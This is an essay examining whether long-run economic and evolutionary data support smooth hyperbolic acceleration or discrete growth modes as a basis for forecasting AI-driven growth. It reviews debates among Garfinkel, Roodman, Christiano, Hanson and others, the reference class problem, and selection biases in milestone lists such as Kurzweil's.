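Ben Garfinkel, a researcher in AI governance, made the main case against a smooth acceleration in *Does Economic History Point Toward a Singularity?* (2020). He accepts that growth rose in the centuries around the industrial revolution, but found almost no evidence that this rise continued an older hyperbolic trend. He thinks a one-off change fits the evidence at least as well.

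His main reason is that most premodern figures are extremely unreliable. As far as he could tell, Kremer's population estimates for 10,000 to 400 B.C. all come from one speculative paragraph in a book published decades earlier. Agreement between sources is weak evidence that they are right. Roodman notes that published estimates rarely differ by more than 30 percent, but also that their authors have copied and adjusted one another's figures. AI Impacts' *Historical economic growth trends* reports that growth rates have risen roughly in line with the size of the economy, but it uses De Long's series, which relies on Kremer's population figures, so it is hardly independent support.

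Whether population growth appears to have sped up or slowed down after the year 1 depends on the population estimate for that year. Kremer's table has 4 million people in 10,000 B.C., 170 million in the year 1 and 425 million in 1500, so growth rose from 0.037 percent a year before the year 1 to 0.061 percent after it. If the true figure for the year 1 was 255 million, which is 50 percent higher, growth instead fell from 0.042 to 0.034 percent. An error of that size is quite possible, because a database that Roodman used to weight his data gives an uncertainty of 75 percent in either direction for that year.

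Roodman checked how much such errors could affect his result. He lowered all the figures by their full uncertainty, then raised them all, and the median date moved only between 2043 and 2050. But because the check shifts every early figure in the same direction, it doesn't cover errors where one figure is too low while its neighbors are about right. Such an error could create or hide an acceleration within the farming era.

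The income estimates are no better. De Long's method implies that income per head rose substantially between the years 1 and 1000 and only slightly over the next 500 years. Roodman points out that the economic historian Angus Maddison later estimated a small fall in the first period and a clear rise in the second.

Hanson's growth modes depend on even older figures. For about 750,000 B.C., he used an estimate of half a million people from a paper that multiplied an inhabited area by a population density. Roodman repeated the multiplication and got 9.65 million, more than the usual estimate for 10,000 B.C. He wrote to the estimate's author, who readily assumed that the paper contained an error. Hanson's figure for two million years ago is also weak, because it counts only the breeding population from which people today descend. Bad data therefore weaken the model with separate jumps as well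 as the smooth one.

Garfinkel also fitted a curve to the population data up to 1700. His range for the exponent that Roodman calls B was about -0.2 to 0.5, so he could not rule out plain exponential growth, though he cautioned that the data were too poor to give this result much weight. Roodman replied that Garfinkel had mostly argued against an exponent of exactly 1, when any value above 0 is enough for growth to accelerate without limit. The objection is fair, and most of Garfinkel's range lies above 0. The range excludes Kremer's version of the model, in which B is 1, but allows a gentler acceleration.

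Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, replied in the comments on Garfinkel's post. He provisionally accepted that the estimate for the year 1 could be wrong by a factor of two, which is too large an error to support any inference about growth on either side of that year. But he thought this removed only one piece of evidence for smooth acceleration. Growth was still much faster after 10,000 B.C. than before, and it rose between 1500 and the twentieth century, the period with the best data. He saw no reason to assume separate jumps where data are missing, since the belief in two great revolutions rests partly on the same kind of guesswork.

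Garfinkel answered that farming and industrial societies differ in too many ways for one equation to describe both. In farming societies, nearly all energy came from plants and animals, most people could not read, and organized research hardly existed. Christiano replied that a long list of causes makes a jump less likely, unless something made them all change together. If they changed at different times, growth would rise gradually. Garfinkel thought they had changed within the same few centuries, even if nobody fully understands why. One possible explanation he gave was that growing trade raised English wages, high wages made labor-saving machines worthwhile, and cheap coal was available to power them.

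Archaeologists can roughly estimate how many people were alive in a period from the number of radiocarbon-dated remains. Garfinkel found that these records often show a burst of population growth, which researchers usually attribute to intensive farming. Christiano noticed that the bursts come at different times in different regions, and he suspected that some researchers date the start of intensive farming by the burst itself. Roodman found the evidence more persuasive than Christiano did, calling it his favorite part of Garfinkel's work. He agreed that growth may have accelerated in episodes, though he knew of no simple theory that would predict them.

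More recent studies of world population have not settled the matter. *The End of Hyperbolic Growth in Human Population and CO₂ Emissions* (2025) finds roughly exponential growth from 10,000 to 3000 B.C., then an acceleration, then a switch to a faster regime around 1693. *Global Population and Carrying Capacity in the Anthropocene* (2025) instead finds that the growth rate increased 4.5-fold after about 5500 B.C., in the middle of that first, roughly exponential period. *Global population crisis scenarios predicted by a general nonlinear dynamical model* (2025) offers one equation that can produce exponential, hyperbolic or leveling-off growth, and fits it to different periods separately. This flexibility makes the equation useful for description, but a good fit doesn't show which pattern population growth actually followed.

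### Would a smooth process look stepped anyway?

Christiano also debated the question with Erdil in the comments on Erdil's essay about phase transitions. Erdil began by calling the evidence for separate phases very strong. He based this less on the growth figures than on history in general, because cities, smaller families and less authoritarian government all arrived with industry. He was mystified that so many people took hyperbolic growth seriously when income per head in Britain and the United States had grown at a roughly constant rate for two centuries.

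Christiano disputed the constant rate. British income per head went from about £2,300 in 1800 to £4,900 in 1900 and £24,400 in 2000, so it grew more than twice as fast in the second century as in the first. He admitted that a hyperbolic model would have predicted growth about four times as fast.

They then discussed the number of parameters, or adjustable numbers, in each model. Christiano counted eight in Hanson's, while Roodman's has four. Extra parameters make a model easier to fit to any series, so a close fit is less impressive. Erdil responded by sketching a phase model with only five. One sets how many doublings a phase usually lasts, two describe the range of speed-ups, one covers random variation from year to year, and one controls how smooth the transitions are.

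Christiano proposed fitting both models to the data every hundred years and comparing their predictions for the next hundred. He guessed that Roodman's would give higher probabilities to what happened. Erdil thought this possible but cared more narrowly about how well each model predicts that output will grow more than eightfold in the time its previous doubling took. Christiano answered that history contains at most one such case and Erdil counted two, so these cases give little basis for choosing between the models.

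Christiano suggested drawing about ten random histories from Roodman's smooth model and fitting Hanson's type of curve to each. He expected these histories to look about as stepped as real history. Random shocks push growth above or below its trend, and because growth builds on itself, a lucky century can look like the start of a new era. Erdil agreed the test was worth doing, but neither reported a result. If Christiano is right, the close fit of Hanson's curve is no evidence of separate modes, because a process without them would give a similar fit.

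British records provided the most concrete evidence. Christiano cited estimates that total output grew by an average of 0.6 percent a year from 1476 to 1781 and by 2 percent from then until the early 1900s. Growth varied within both periods, from about 1 percent around 1781 to more than 3 percent later in the twentieth century, although the averages make the increase look like a step. Even at 0.6 percent a year, output doubles in about 115 years, while other farming societies took more than a thousand. Christiano asked whether the transition had already happened by 1476.

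Erdil had dated its start to the first half of the seventeenth century, partly because income per head seemed to break from its trend around 1650. He now saw that total output had no such break, and that the English Civil War might have caused the one in income per head. He agreed that the British figures were evidence against his model and for a smoother one, and said the picture was less clear than he had thought. But he still would not trust a hyperbolic model to predict the next transition.

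Roodman's exponent gives some idea of how much acceleration to expect without a jump. Between the midpoints of the two British periods, output grew about ninefold. With B at 0.55, an economy nine times as large should grow about 3.3 times as fast, which is also the ratio of 2 percent to 0.6 percent. This match is weak evidence, because Britain borrowed ideas from elsewhere and was an unusual country, but it does show that even a threefold rise in the growth rate need not be a break.

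### The trouble since 1960

The years since 1960 are a tiny part of the record in calendar time, but a much larger part when measured in doublings of output. Output has doubled about every 20 years since then, or roughly three times. With B at 0.55, growth should have become about three times as fast over that period, but it has slowed.

The gap between a smooth hyperbolic curve and actual growth widens every year, because the curve's growth rate equals 1 divided by the product of B and the number of years left until infinity. A curve that reaches infinity in 2047 therefore needs growth of about 9 percent in 2026, nearly three times the 3.1 percent that the International Monetary Fund expects. If growth resumed its acceleration from that actual rate, the curve would reach infinity around 2085 instead.

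In Kremer's explanation of the slowdown, technology eventually improves faster than population can grow. Incomes then rise, and richer people have fewer children, so better technology no longer leads to a larger population. This fits his account of earlier history but weakens the forecast. Without that feedback, the trend will not continue unless something else increases the number of researchers as output grows. Some supporters of the model expect AI to do this.

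Roodman also finds steady growth puzzling. Standard growth theory produces it only if some input grows steadily for reasons outside the model. Population is the natural candidate, but its growth in the United States fell from 2.9 percent a year in the 1820s to 0.7 percent in the 2010s, while income per person kept growing at about the same pace. Without a good theory of steady growth, he finds it hard to rule out that the last two centuries are a temporary departure from the longer trend.

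A model with separate modes predicts steady growth between transitions. The period since 1960 fits that general idea well but fits Hanson's estimated curve poorly, because the curve has growth rising toward 12 percent. Erdil also gave a 20 percent chance that the slowdown isn't real, because changes in the kinds of goods people buy make inflation hard to measure.

### What each model expects next

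If growth comes in separate modes, its rate stays roughly constant until a new mode takes over, and the change can be large and come with less than ten years of warning. In a hyperbolic model, growth accelerates continuously, and each doubling of the economy takes about a third less time than the one before. After a doubling in 19 years, like the one from 2000 to 2019, the next three would take about 13, 9 and 6 years. The economy would have to double about 12 times, over some 40 years, before it could grow 100 times faster.

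For AI, the models therefore differ more in how much warning there would be than in whether a great speed-up is possible. In a smooth model, people have several doublings, each shorter than the last, in which to notice what is happening. Christiano pointed out in his reply to Garfinkel that even continuous growth could look abrupt from outside. If an automated part of the economy doubled every year or two, it would add at least 5 percentage points to total growth by the time it made up a tenth of output, and about twice as much a year or two later.

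*A Note on Historical Economic Growth* argues that explosive growth this century is plausible under either model, though the case for it is somewhat weaker without a history of smooth acceleration. It also suggests that history may combine periods of continuous acceleration with distinct modes. Roodman added that separate modes can lead to the same kind of runaway growth as a hyperbola. If the next mode doubled output every few days, the one after it might also arrive within days.

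### How far the data can decide

The long-run data firmly rule out one constant growth rate for all of history. They cannot show whether growth accelerated during the farming era, because plausible errors in a few estimates are as large as the effect. The better data since 1500 count against the simplest version of each model. Roodman's curve is too low for the nineteenth century and too high for recent decades, while Hanson's model predicts much faster growth than the world now has.

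The British data are good, and they make the arrival of industry look gradual, so it may not have been a jump. How gradual it looks depends on the comparison, since three centuries is a long time for the people living through it but only a third of the time that Hanson's farming economy took to double. The case for a separate transition is stronger for farming. Christiano accepted in principle that growth could change abruptly once people produced more food than they found, because the two sources need not grow at the same rate. But the population figures from that time are mostly guesses, so there is hardly any data to show whether growth jumped.

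## Who chose the cases, and what changes if others are chosen?

Even with perfect figures for ancient populations, a forecaster would still have to choose which past events to compare with AI. Philosophers have discussed this kind of problem since the nineteenth century. The English logician John Venn gave an invented example in *The Logic of Chance*, first published in 1866. In it, living in Madeira harms nine out of ten Englishmen but helps nine out of ten people with tuberculosis. These figures could both be true, but John Smith is an Englishman with tuberculosis, so one suggests that living there would harm him and the other that it would help him.

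Hans Reichenbach, a twentieth-century philosopher who defined probabilities as long-run frequencies, discussed this as the problem of the reference class. He advised using the narrowest class for which reliable statistics exist. For John Smith, that would be English patients with tuberculosis who had moved to Madeira, if there were reliable statistics on them. But a narrower class has fewer members, and the narrowest class for an AI takeoff, earlier AI takeoffs, has none. A forecaster has to choose a wider class, such as new technologies, new kinds of economy, new species or failed prophecies.

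In *The reference class problem is your problem too*, Hájek argues that versions of the problem affect both Reichenbach's definition of probability and its main rivals, including the view that a probability is a person's degree of belief. He proposes to treat every probability as conditional. John Smith then has one chance of recovery given that he is English and another given that he has tuberculosis, and neither is his "real" chance. Hájek concedes that this doesn't tell John Smith which number to act on. Read this way, Hanson's figures describe how fast the economy would grow given that a new growth mode arrives and resembles the old ones, but not how likely AI is to start one.

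Statistics can help people choose a reference class when they make many predictions at once. An insurer with a million customers can check which ways of grouping them have given accurate forecasts. Roth and Tolbert (2025), in *Resolving the Reference Class Problem at Scale*, argue that purely statistical tools can greatly reduce the reference class problem in such settings but cannot solve it for an individual case. That limit applies here because the next great transition is an individual case.

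### Growth modes or takeovers?

Hanson's *Outside View of Singularity* (2008) shows how much can depend on the choice of cases. He used four (animal brains, humans, farming and industry) to forecast how fast the next transition would be and who would gain from it. He thought the advantage of going first had shrunk each time, because fewer generations now pass in each doubling, people can copy a new idea without descending from its inventors, and economies have become more dependent on one another. Britain, for instance, started the industrial revolution but gained little over the rest of Western Europe. He therefore expected only moderate inequality after the next transition, and did not expect an AI in a basement to take over the world.

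Tim Tyler, a regular commenter, replied under the post that Hanson had compared AI with the wrong class of events. He likened learning about AI from farming and industry to learning about neutron stars from gold and lead. He preferred "genetic takeovers", a term from the chemist A. G. Cairns-Smith, who suggested that the first living things carried their hereditary information in minerals until nucleic acids replaced them. Farming was an idea that competed with other ideas about how to live, but Tyler thought AI would compete with human brains, and so with humans. This class is far more alarming than Hanson's because in a takeover the old carrier of information is displaced.

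Hanson found the category hard to understand because Tyler was using "genetic" as a metaphor and almost every innovation is an idea. He also wrote that an analyst should collect as much relevant data as possible, then use statistical inference to find what can be left out without changing the results much, rather than begin by picking the right data. A critic who supplies a missing case is therefore more useful than one who calls an existing case irrelevant. Tyler answered that he had not asked Hanson to discard anything, and that there was more evidence to use than the recent economic successes of our ancestors.

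Hanson's advice is good for someone with hundreds of cases. With only four, dropping any one changes the results, and dropping brain growth alone makes the range for the next speed-up far wider. The advice also depends on knowing which data are relevant, which was the point in dispute. Tyler's class cannot yield a growth forecast at all, because nobody has a figure for the speed of the mineral takeover or of the takeover of genes by culture. The first is a hypothesis about events that left no clear trace, and the second is at best still under way. The class does give a reason to doubt Hanson's conclusion about inequality, because all his human transitions left humans in charge.

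Yudkowsky calls this kind of exchange "reference class tennis". In *“Outside View!” as Conversation-Halter* (2010), he describes a LessWrong writer who had grouped belief in a coming singularity with other beliefs that a new world was coming, which had supposedly never come true. Yudkowsky wrote that if he had to play reference class tennis, he would put self-improving AI in a class with the origin of life and the shift from design by evolution to design by humans. The lesson he drew from that class is that anyone who expects things to go on roughly as before will look absurdly cautious. Whatever happened, people could say afterward that it resembled the class that had predicted it.

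He preferred to reason about causes, and thought an outside view should replace such reasoning only when there are many past cases that resemble each other about as closely as they resemble the next one. Students' predictions of when they will finish their homework meet this standard. In one study he mentions, students who expected to finish an essay ten days early finished one day early, which was also when they said they had finished similar work before. Hanson's cases fall well short of the standard, since the growth of animal brains has little in common with the growth of a steam-powered economy.

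Hanson replied that he had not tried to close the discussion. He said he had spent far more time than most people on Yudkowsky's arguments and had offered much more in response than this one projection. He thought inside and outside views differ only in degree. Outside views use concepts closer to the surface, and people should ask how reliable each concept has been. Growth rates are more reliable than "optimization" because other people can check them. But a quantity can be easy to measure and still be irrelevant, and Yudkowsky suspected that people often look for a reference class that supports what they already believe.

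### Lists that biologists made

Biologists have drawn up lists of great transitions for other purposes, so these lists are a useful check. The best known comes from John Maynard Smith and Eörs Szathmáry's 1995 book on the major transitions in evolution. Martin (2011), in *Early evolution without a tree of life*, summarizes the list as eight entries: replicating molecules in compartments, chromosomes, DNA and protein, eukaryotes (organisms whose cells have a nucleus), sex, multicellular life, colonies and human societies.

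The transitions on this list do not come steadily faster. Life probably had compartments, chromosomes and DNA by the time it left its earliest undisputed traces, well over three billion years ago. The oldest widely accepted eukaryotic fossils are about 1.65 billion years old. So three transitions came fairly early, more than a billion years passed before the next, and the gaps shrank only after that. Martin puts half of the eight transitions in early evolution, but suggests that biologists may give that period so much space because they wish they knew more about it.

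He also sets out two rival lists. The biochemist Nick Lane chose ten great inventions, including photosynthesis, sight, warm blood, consciousness and death. The geneticist Eugene Koonin chose six transitions, among them protein folds, viruses and the main groups of animals. Eukaryotes are the only entry that clearly appears on all three lists, but they are missing from Hanson's list.

Even the 1995 list may group transitions that have little in common. McShea and Simpson (2011), in *The miscellaneous transitions in evolution*, ask what "theoretical unity" could connect the transitions that led to people. If fish, reptiles, mammals and humans form an ascending series, there should be some scale on which reptiles score higher than fish and lower than mammals. A skeptic could say that no such scale exists and that the series is left over from the Great Chain of Being, the ancient ranking of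 creatures from lower to higher with humans near the top.

Okasha (2022), in *The Major Transitions in Evolution*, traces the mixture to two definitions in the original book. Under one, a major transition changes how living things store and pass on information. Under the other, entities that used to reproduce independently can afterwards reproduce only as parts of a larger whole, as when single cells became the cells of an animal. Szathmáry has defended using both, because forming a larger whole often seems to need a new way of passing on information. Okasha keeps only the second definition, which removes the genetic code, the move from RNA to DNA, sex and human language from the list.

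Herron (2020) reaches a similar position with an explicit rule that would count all and only the events that create a new level of selection. The rule makes the cases more alike, but it excludes sex and language, two of the main events in Yudkowsky's account. It would also exclude farming and industry, yet include the colonies of the Portuguese man o' war. Mills, Macalady and colleagues (2025), in *A reassessment of the “hard-steps” model for the evolution of intelligent life*, warn that using major transitions as a list of milestones on the way to humans is a category error.

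Some of these transitions also happened more than once. Okasha cites an estimate that multicellular life arose at least 16 times. According to *The origin of multicellularity in cyanobacteria*, bacteria may have formed simple multicellular bodies more than 1.5 billion years before eukaryotes did. A timeline with a single entry for multicellular life normally uses the origin of animals, because humans are animals. Using the bacterial date instead would put the entry before the first eukaryotes.

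Researchers who study how likely intelligent life is use a different kind of list, made up of "hard steps": evolutionary steps that were necessary for humans but would normally take much longer than a planet stays habitable. Mills and colleagues compared eight published lists of two to ten steps each. The steps listed most often were the origin of life, oxygen-producing photosynthesis, eukaryotes, animals and *Homo sapiens*. The gaps between them average 0.84 billion years, and the longest is only two to three times the shortest. The gap between eukaryotes and animals is about 1.1 billion years or about half a billion, depending on which fossils count as the first eukaryotes, but the gaps don't shrink steadily in either case.

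This list isn't neutral either. Hanson was among those who proposed, based on reasoning about how observers come to exist, that hard steps should be roughly evenly spaced, and Mills and colleagues use spacing as one test of a good candidate. People who expect even gaps may favor steps that produce them, just as people who expect acceleration may favor events that speed things up. Still, the even spacing shows that a reasonable list of the most important events in the history of life need not show acceleration.

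### Adding the usual omissions

Another test is to keep the four events Hanson chose in 2008 and add plausible candidates that he left out. In *Major problems in evolutionary transitions*, O'Malley and Powell (2015) complain that the standard biological theory overlooks the rise of oxygen on Earth through photosynthesis and the acquisition of mitochondria, the structures that supply most eukaryotic cells with energy. Printing and computers are obvious candidates from human history.

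| Added event | Approximate date | Do the gaps still shorten? | Does the measured pace still rise? |
|---|---|---|---|
| Oxygen-producing photosynthesis | At least 2.4 billion years ago | Not at first: about 0.8 billion years to eukaryotes, then 1 billion to brains | Nobody has a comparable measure |
| Eukaryotic cells | At least 1.65 billion years ago | Not at first, for the same reason | Nobody has a comparable measure |
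| Printing in Europe | 1450 | Yes: over 9,000 years after farming, then about 300 to industry | Too close to industry to tell |
| Electronic computers | 1945 | Yes: less than two centuries after industry | No: world growth has since slowed |

If the list includes photosynthesis and eukaryotes, three gaps of roughly 0.8, 1 and 0.6 billion years come before the arrival of humans. The next two gaps are about two million and ten thousand years. The acceleration therefore starts where the list switches from biological to human events. That could be because humans really changed the pace, or because the people who draw up such lists know and care more about recent events.

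Including printing makes the dates accelerate more smoothly, but its effect on growth is hard to see. A farming economy took about 900 years to double, and industry followed printing after only 300, too soon for a separate growth rate to appear. British output was already growing by 0.6 percent a year from 1476, the year William Caxton set up England's first press, but that growth could be used either to argue for including printing or to date the start of industry earlier.

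Adding computers would weaken the pattern most, because world growth is slower now than in the decades after they appeared. The economist Robert Solow remarked in 1987 that computers were visible everywhere except in the productivity statistics. If Hanson had included them as a speed-up of zero halvings, alongside his 7.3, 7.9 and 7.2, the average would fall to 5.6, and the 95 percent range for the next transition would run from a slowdown of about 200 times to a speed-up of nearly 500,000 times.

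The range is too wide to be useful because the four numbers mix how often a famous invention changes the growth rate with how large the change is when it happens. Hanson's list bears only on the size. Anyone who forecasts AI's effect by treating it as an invention also needs to know how often inventions change the growth rate, and most famous ones left it about where it was. Hanson can reply that he forecasts the next growth mode, whatever causes it. A commenter under *Outside View of Singularity* made this point, adding that advanced AI was the most plausible candidate for something that could double the economy every couple of weeks. The case for AI as the cause then has to come from outside the list.

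### Why a list of speed-ups always speeds up

The five eras in Hanson's 2008 article are certain to appear in order of rising speed, whatever history was like, because an event gets onto his list only if it brought a faster pace than the era before it. If a fair procedure had chosen the eras, their rising order would be quite impressive. Five different speeds can come in 120 orders, only one of which rises all the way, so the chance of getting it by luck would be 1 in 120.

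Noise can easily produce a list of eras, each faster than the last. If we draw a hundred independent random numbers, treat them as speeds, and write down only those higher than every number before them, we will usually end up with around five "eras". The first number always makes the list, the second has a one in two chance, the third one in three, and so on down to one in a hundred. These chances add up to an average of 5.2 numbers on the list.

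Hanson also fitted curves to a series of output estimates, but this doesn't fully answer the criticism. In both of his formulas, faster modes take over from slower ones, so the total growth rate never falls. A lasting slowdown would make the fit worse, but it could not appear as an era. Growth is much faster now than in 10,000 B.C., but counting the eras and noting that each was faster than the last adds no further evidence of acceleration.

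The biological lists have a related weakness. Okasha points out that the first organisms had the lowest possible number of levels of organization, so even aimless change would have raised the maximum over time. The rise alone therefore doesn't establish the built-in tendency that some evolutionary theorists see for life to form ever larger wholes.

Selection of this kind can explain why the speeds rise, but it does not explain why the eras get shorter. If random numbers arrive at a steady rate, records become rarer, because each new one has to beat a larger crowd. After T years, the chance that the next record comes within a further g years is

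g / (T + g)

The chance reaches one half only when g equals T, so the typical wait is as long as all the time that came before it. If the clock starts with animal brains 600 million years ago, the chance of another record within two million years of humans' arrival would have been about 1 in 300. The chance of one more within 10,000 years of farming's arrival would have been about 1 in 60,000. The modern eras therefore came much sooner than we would expect from steady random draws.

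Attempts need not come at a steady rate, since a larger population tries more things. If the number of attempts keeps doubling at a fixed interval, the latest interval always contains about as many attempts as all the earlier ones combined. It therefore has about an even chance of containing the record so far, and records arrive at a roughly constant rate. For records to come faster and faster, the number of attempts must grow faster than exponentially, as the human population did for long stretches. This would be a real acceleration, much like the one in Kremer's model, where more people have more ideas. The shortening of the eras is therefore better evidence of acceleration than the rising speeds, unless the eras only seem to shorten because recent events are better remembered.

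The shortening of the eras is not fully independent of their speeds, however. In Hanson's account, each human era lasts for seven to ten doublings. If that is right, a faster era has to be shorter, so the two patterns are one. The sizes of the jumps are also hard to explain by simple selection. When random numbers follow a bell curve, new records beat the old ones by smaller and smaller amounts, while each of Hanson's eras grows at least 60 times as fast as the last. Numbers with much more extreme outliers could produce jumps like that, so this is evidence only against the simplest kind of noise.

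### Choices that leave no trace

Selection can distort a result even when nobody sets out to find a pattern. The statisticians Andrew Gelman and Eric Loken explained how in *The Garden of Forking Paths* (2013). A researcher who runs a single analysis may still make a dozen decisions along the way, each sensible given the data. Different data would have led the same researcher to different sensible decisions. The usual calculation of how surprising a result is, however, is valid only if the analysis was fixed beforehand. When it wasn't, the result is less surprising than it appears, even if the researcher tried no alternatives and did nothing dishonest.

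The history of growth has many such forks. An analyst can measure population, output, brain size or the number of new designs, and can start the human era two million or 200,000 years ago. The analyst can count industry as one transition or two, and date an era from its first appearance or from when it became dominant. An analyst can also treat brains as a full case, use them as a reference point or leave them out. Six choices with two options each give 64 analyses. Hanson has published most of his changes of mind, including lists that began with the universe, brains, hunting or natural selection, and he gave reasons for them. But nobody can know what he would have chosen if the numbers had come out differently.

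The close match between the numbers of doublings in hunting and farming had only about a 9 percent chance of arising by luck. But an analyst might also have noticed similar speed-ups, similar total growth per era, a constant ratio between the lengths of eras, or a constant ratio between their starting populations. If each of these five patterns had an independent 9 percent chance of arising by luck, at least one would appear about 38 percent of the time. The patterns overlap, so the true figure is probably lower, but it is well above 9 percent.

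### Must a forecaster use some class?

Every forecast depends on some choice about which cases belong together. A person who expects growth to stay near 3 percent is relying on the years since about 1960. Yudkowsky's causal reasoning uses no explicit class of past cases, but it still groups things under words such as "intelligence" and "self-improvement", and Hanson asked him to defend those groupings by their track record.

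The AI forecaster Daniel Kokotajlo thinks the argument has gone wrong partly because of the vocabulary. In *Taboo "Outside View"* (2021), he lists things people call an outside view, including reference classes, trend lines, expert surveys, gut feelings about what is likely, and distrust of anything that sounds like science fiction. He guessed that only about a fifth of uses involved a reference class. The good results psychologists found for reference classes then make the other methods seem better supported than they are. He recommends dropping the phrase and naming the method.

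Kokotajlo distinguishes a reference class from an analogy, which he describes as similar but with lower standards, since the sample can be small and the resemblance loose. By that definition, the argument from past transitions is an analogy that uses numbers. One reader who liked Kokotajlo's essay said that calling Hanson's sequence from farming to industry to AI an "outside view" overstated the strength of the reasoning, but still used the term for arguments based on patterns rather than mechanisms. Another thought a permanent ban on the term was far too strong and found the distinction between inside and outside views very useful in practice.

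He accepts reference classes where they exist, and mentions Tom Davidson's work on when transformative AI might arrive, which used four that had data. Using several classes reduces dependence on any one, but they have to be combined carefully. Suppose a forecaster gives equal weight to Hanson's growth modes, which imply a new doubling time of two weeks, and to famous inventions, which leave it at today's 23 years. Averaging the doubling times gives about eleven and a half years, while averaging the growth rates gives a doubling time of about four weeks. Neither number comes from any past case. The forecaster should instead average the probabilities and say that almost no change and an enormous change are equally likely.

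Averaging also doesn't settle which reference classes to include or how much weight to give each. Lists that share farming and industry are not independent evidence, so three of them should not count three times as much as one. Kokotajlo criticizes the habit of combining a few outside views and a few inside views using weights chosen by intuition. He says this is not what Philip Tetlock, the psychologist who studied unusually accurate forecasters, recommends. Using several classes may help mainly by making disagreement visible, since a reader who sees a weight of one half on growth modes can ask why it isn't a tenth.

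### A rule written first

A better list would start from a rule that its author wrote down before looking at the dates and speeds. Herron's rule comes close, since it refers to levels of selection and not to pace. But AI may not create a new level of selection, in which case his class of transitions would have no bearing on AI.

For economic growth, a rule might admit every change of at least threefold in the doubling time of world output, up or down, that lasts for three doublings or more. It would also name the data series in advance and require that people who did not know the list's purpose date each change. Such a rule would probably admit only two cases, farming and industry. It would exclude writing, printing and computers. It would also exclude brains and the early universe, because they had no economic output, and the arrival of humans, because there was no earlier human economy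 to compare it with.

The details of the rule would still matter. If it used population instead of output, required only a twofold change and set no minimum duration, the latest transition would be a slowdown, the halving of population growth since 1968. Anyone who writes a rule today also already knows about farming and industry, so those two cases can't test it fairly, but the next one could. World output now doubles about every 23 years. Under the threefold rule, AI would count as a transition if output doubled three times in a row, each time in less than eight years, which takes growth of about 9 percent a year.

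## Would any list of remembered events seem to accelerate toward the present?

The best-known law of acceleration relies on dates, not growth rates. Ray Kurzweil's law of accelerating returns holds that technological change is exponential, because each advance provides better tools for making the next. *Machines of Loving Grace* (2025) quotes him as expecting the 21st century to bring "more like 20,000 years of progress" than 100. The number follows from his estimate that the pace of major innovation doubles about every ten years. A decade at twice the pace of the year 2000 counts as 20 years of progress, the next as 40, and so on up to 10,240 for the tenth. The total is 20,460. (If the pace rises smoothly within each decade, it is nearer 15,000.)

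In his 2005 book *The Singularity Is Near*, Kurzweil charted milestones to argue that acceleration is much older than computers. He uses "singularity" to mean a change so profound that people today can hardly foresee what comes after it, and he expects it around 2045. The horizontal axis of his chart shows how many years ago each milestone occurred, and the vertical axis shows how many years passed before the next one. Both axes are logarithmic, so equal distances represent equal ratios. The milestones fall close to a straight line that runs from the early universe, with gaps of billions of years, down to the 20th century, with gaps of a few decades.

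One version pools fifteen lists, from sources that include an encyclopedia, a museum and a Nobel laureate. This gives some protection against one person's tastes. The computer scientist Jaron Lanier had raised that concern in *Postscript Re: Ray Kurzweil* (2000), asking whether such trends predict anything or whether people are just playing connect-the-dots with an arbitrary selection of milestones. But pooling the lists doesn't remove a bias that all their makers share.

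### One over age

Suppose that important events happen at a steady pace, but that people record them at a density proportional to one over their age. An event from 1,000 years ago then has a tenth of the chance of making the list that an equally important event from 100 years ago has. If c sets the overall length of the list, the number of events between ages a and b is

c × ln(b / a)

The number of events listed between two ages depends only on the ratio of those ages, so every tenfold range contains the same number of events. For example, the list has as many events from 4 to 40 years ago as from 400 million to 4 billion years ago.

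The simplest list of this kind has one event per band: 4 billion years ago, 400 million, 40 million and so on, down to 40 and 4. The first gap lasts 3.6 billion years, the second 360 million and the last 36 years. Each gap is nine tenths of the age of the event before it, so the points form a straight line on Kurzweil's axes. If the series continued, the gaps would shrink to zero at the present. Events therefore seem to accelerate, even though we assumed that the pace of history never changed.

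Someone with the same habits of memory in 1026 would have placed the climax in 1026:

| Years before the list | List made in 2026 | List made in 1026 |
|---|---|---|
| 4,000 | 1975 B.C. | 2975 B.C. |
| 400 | 1626 | 626 |
| 40 | 1986 | 986 |
| 4 | 2022 | 1022 |
| Gaps shrink to nothing in | 2026 | 1026 |

If the acceleration were real and the events on the 2026 list were the only important ones, a careful chronicler in 1026 would have found nothing important in the previous 3,000 years, and the shrinking gaps between earlier events would have pointed to a date a thousand years ahead. We can therefore check whether lists made at different times point to the same end date or whether that date moves forward with each new list.

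Psychologists have found something similar in the memory of individuals. *Memory for Time* (2021) compares remembering to looking back along a row of evenly spaced telephone poles, where the distant poles are harder to tell apart than the near ones. *Scale-invariant temporal history (SITH)* describes a model of memory that covers an exponentially long past by giving up accuracy about older events. If two events blur into one whenever their ages differ by less than a fixed percentage, the one-over-age rule follows. History books may not work the same way, though evidence of older events also tends to disappear as rocks erode and documents rot.

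The AI researcher Jürgen Schmidhuber (2007), in *2006: Celebrating 75 Years of AI*, drew a series of this kind and then doubted it. He took 2040 as the end point and counted back in lifetimes of 80 years, doubling the distance each time. The first commercial computers and spacecraft came one lifetime before 2040, Greek democracy 32 lifetimes before, writing 64, agriculture 128, and the spread of modern humans from Africa 512, or about 41,000 years. He asked readers to allow an error of not much more than 10 percent on each date.

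That allowance makes the pattern easy to find. Windows of 10 percent on either side of each date cover 29 percent of a logarithmic timeline. If five candidate events were scattered at random in each doubling, at least one would land in that doubling's window 82 percent of the time. Some entries are also very broad. The one for about 1400 includes the Mongol Empire, gunpowder, European printing, the Reformation and the start of the Scientific Revolution.

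Schmidhuber warned readers to treat the list with caution because he was in his forties, hoped to live to see the end point, and might have noticed only the patterns that suited him. He also wondered whether people and societies follow the one-over-age rule, devoting equal amounts of memory to stretches of time that get exponentially longer the further back they go. That could explain why there have always been plenty of prophets who think the end is near. Elsewhere he imagined historians in 1525 looking back on European printing around 1444, Columbus 48 years later and the Reformation 24 years after that. By continuing to halve the gaps, they could have predicted that history would converge around 1540.

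### Extending the line

Kurzweil's chart stopped about 30 years before he published it. In Washington Monthly's *The Singularity* (2005), Kevin Drum extended it to the previous month and found that, by then, major inventions should have been arriving about a week apart. Kurzweil emailed him that extending the line isn't valid, because a logarithmic scale of years before the present cannot reach into the future. He said the chart was meant only to show that change had accelerated in the past.

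The writer Kevin Kelly went further in *The Singularity Is Always Near*, a 2006 essay in The Technium. He argued that someone who drew the same chart in 1800 would have concluded that the singularity was happening then, as would someone who drew it when the first cities appeared or when radio was new. He concluded that the singularity is always near and never comes.

Kelly partly blames the axes, but overstates their effect in claiming that any chart with two logarithmic scales will show a singularity at the present moment. If a list had one event per century for the past 10,000 years, every gap would be 100 years and the line would be flat. The slope comes from the events on the list, so explaining it requires explaining why those events are there.

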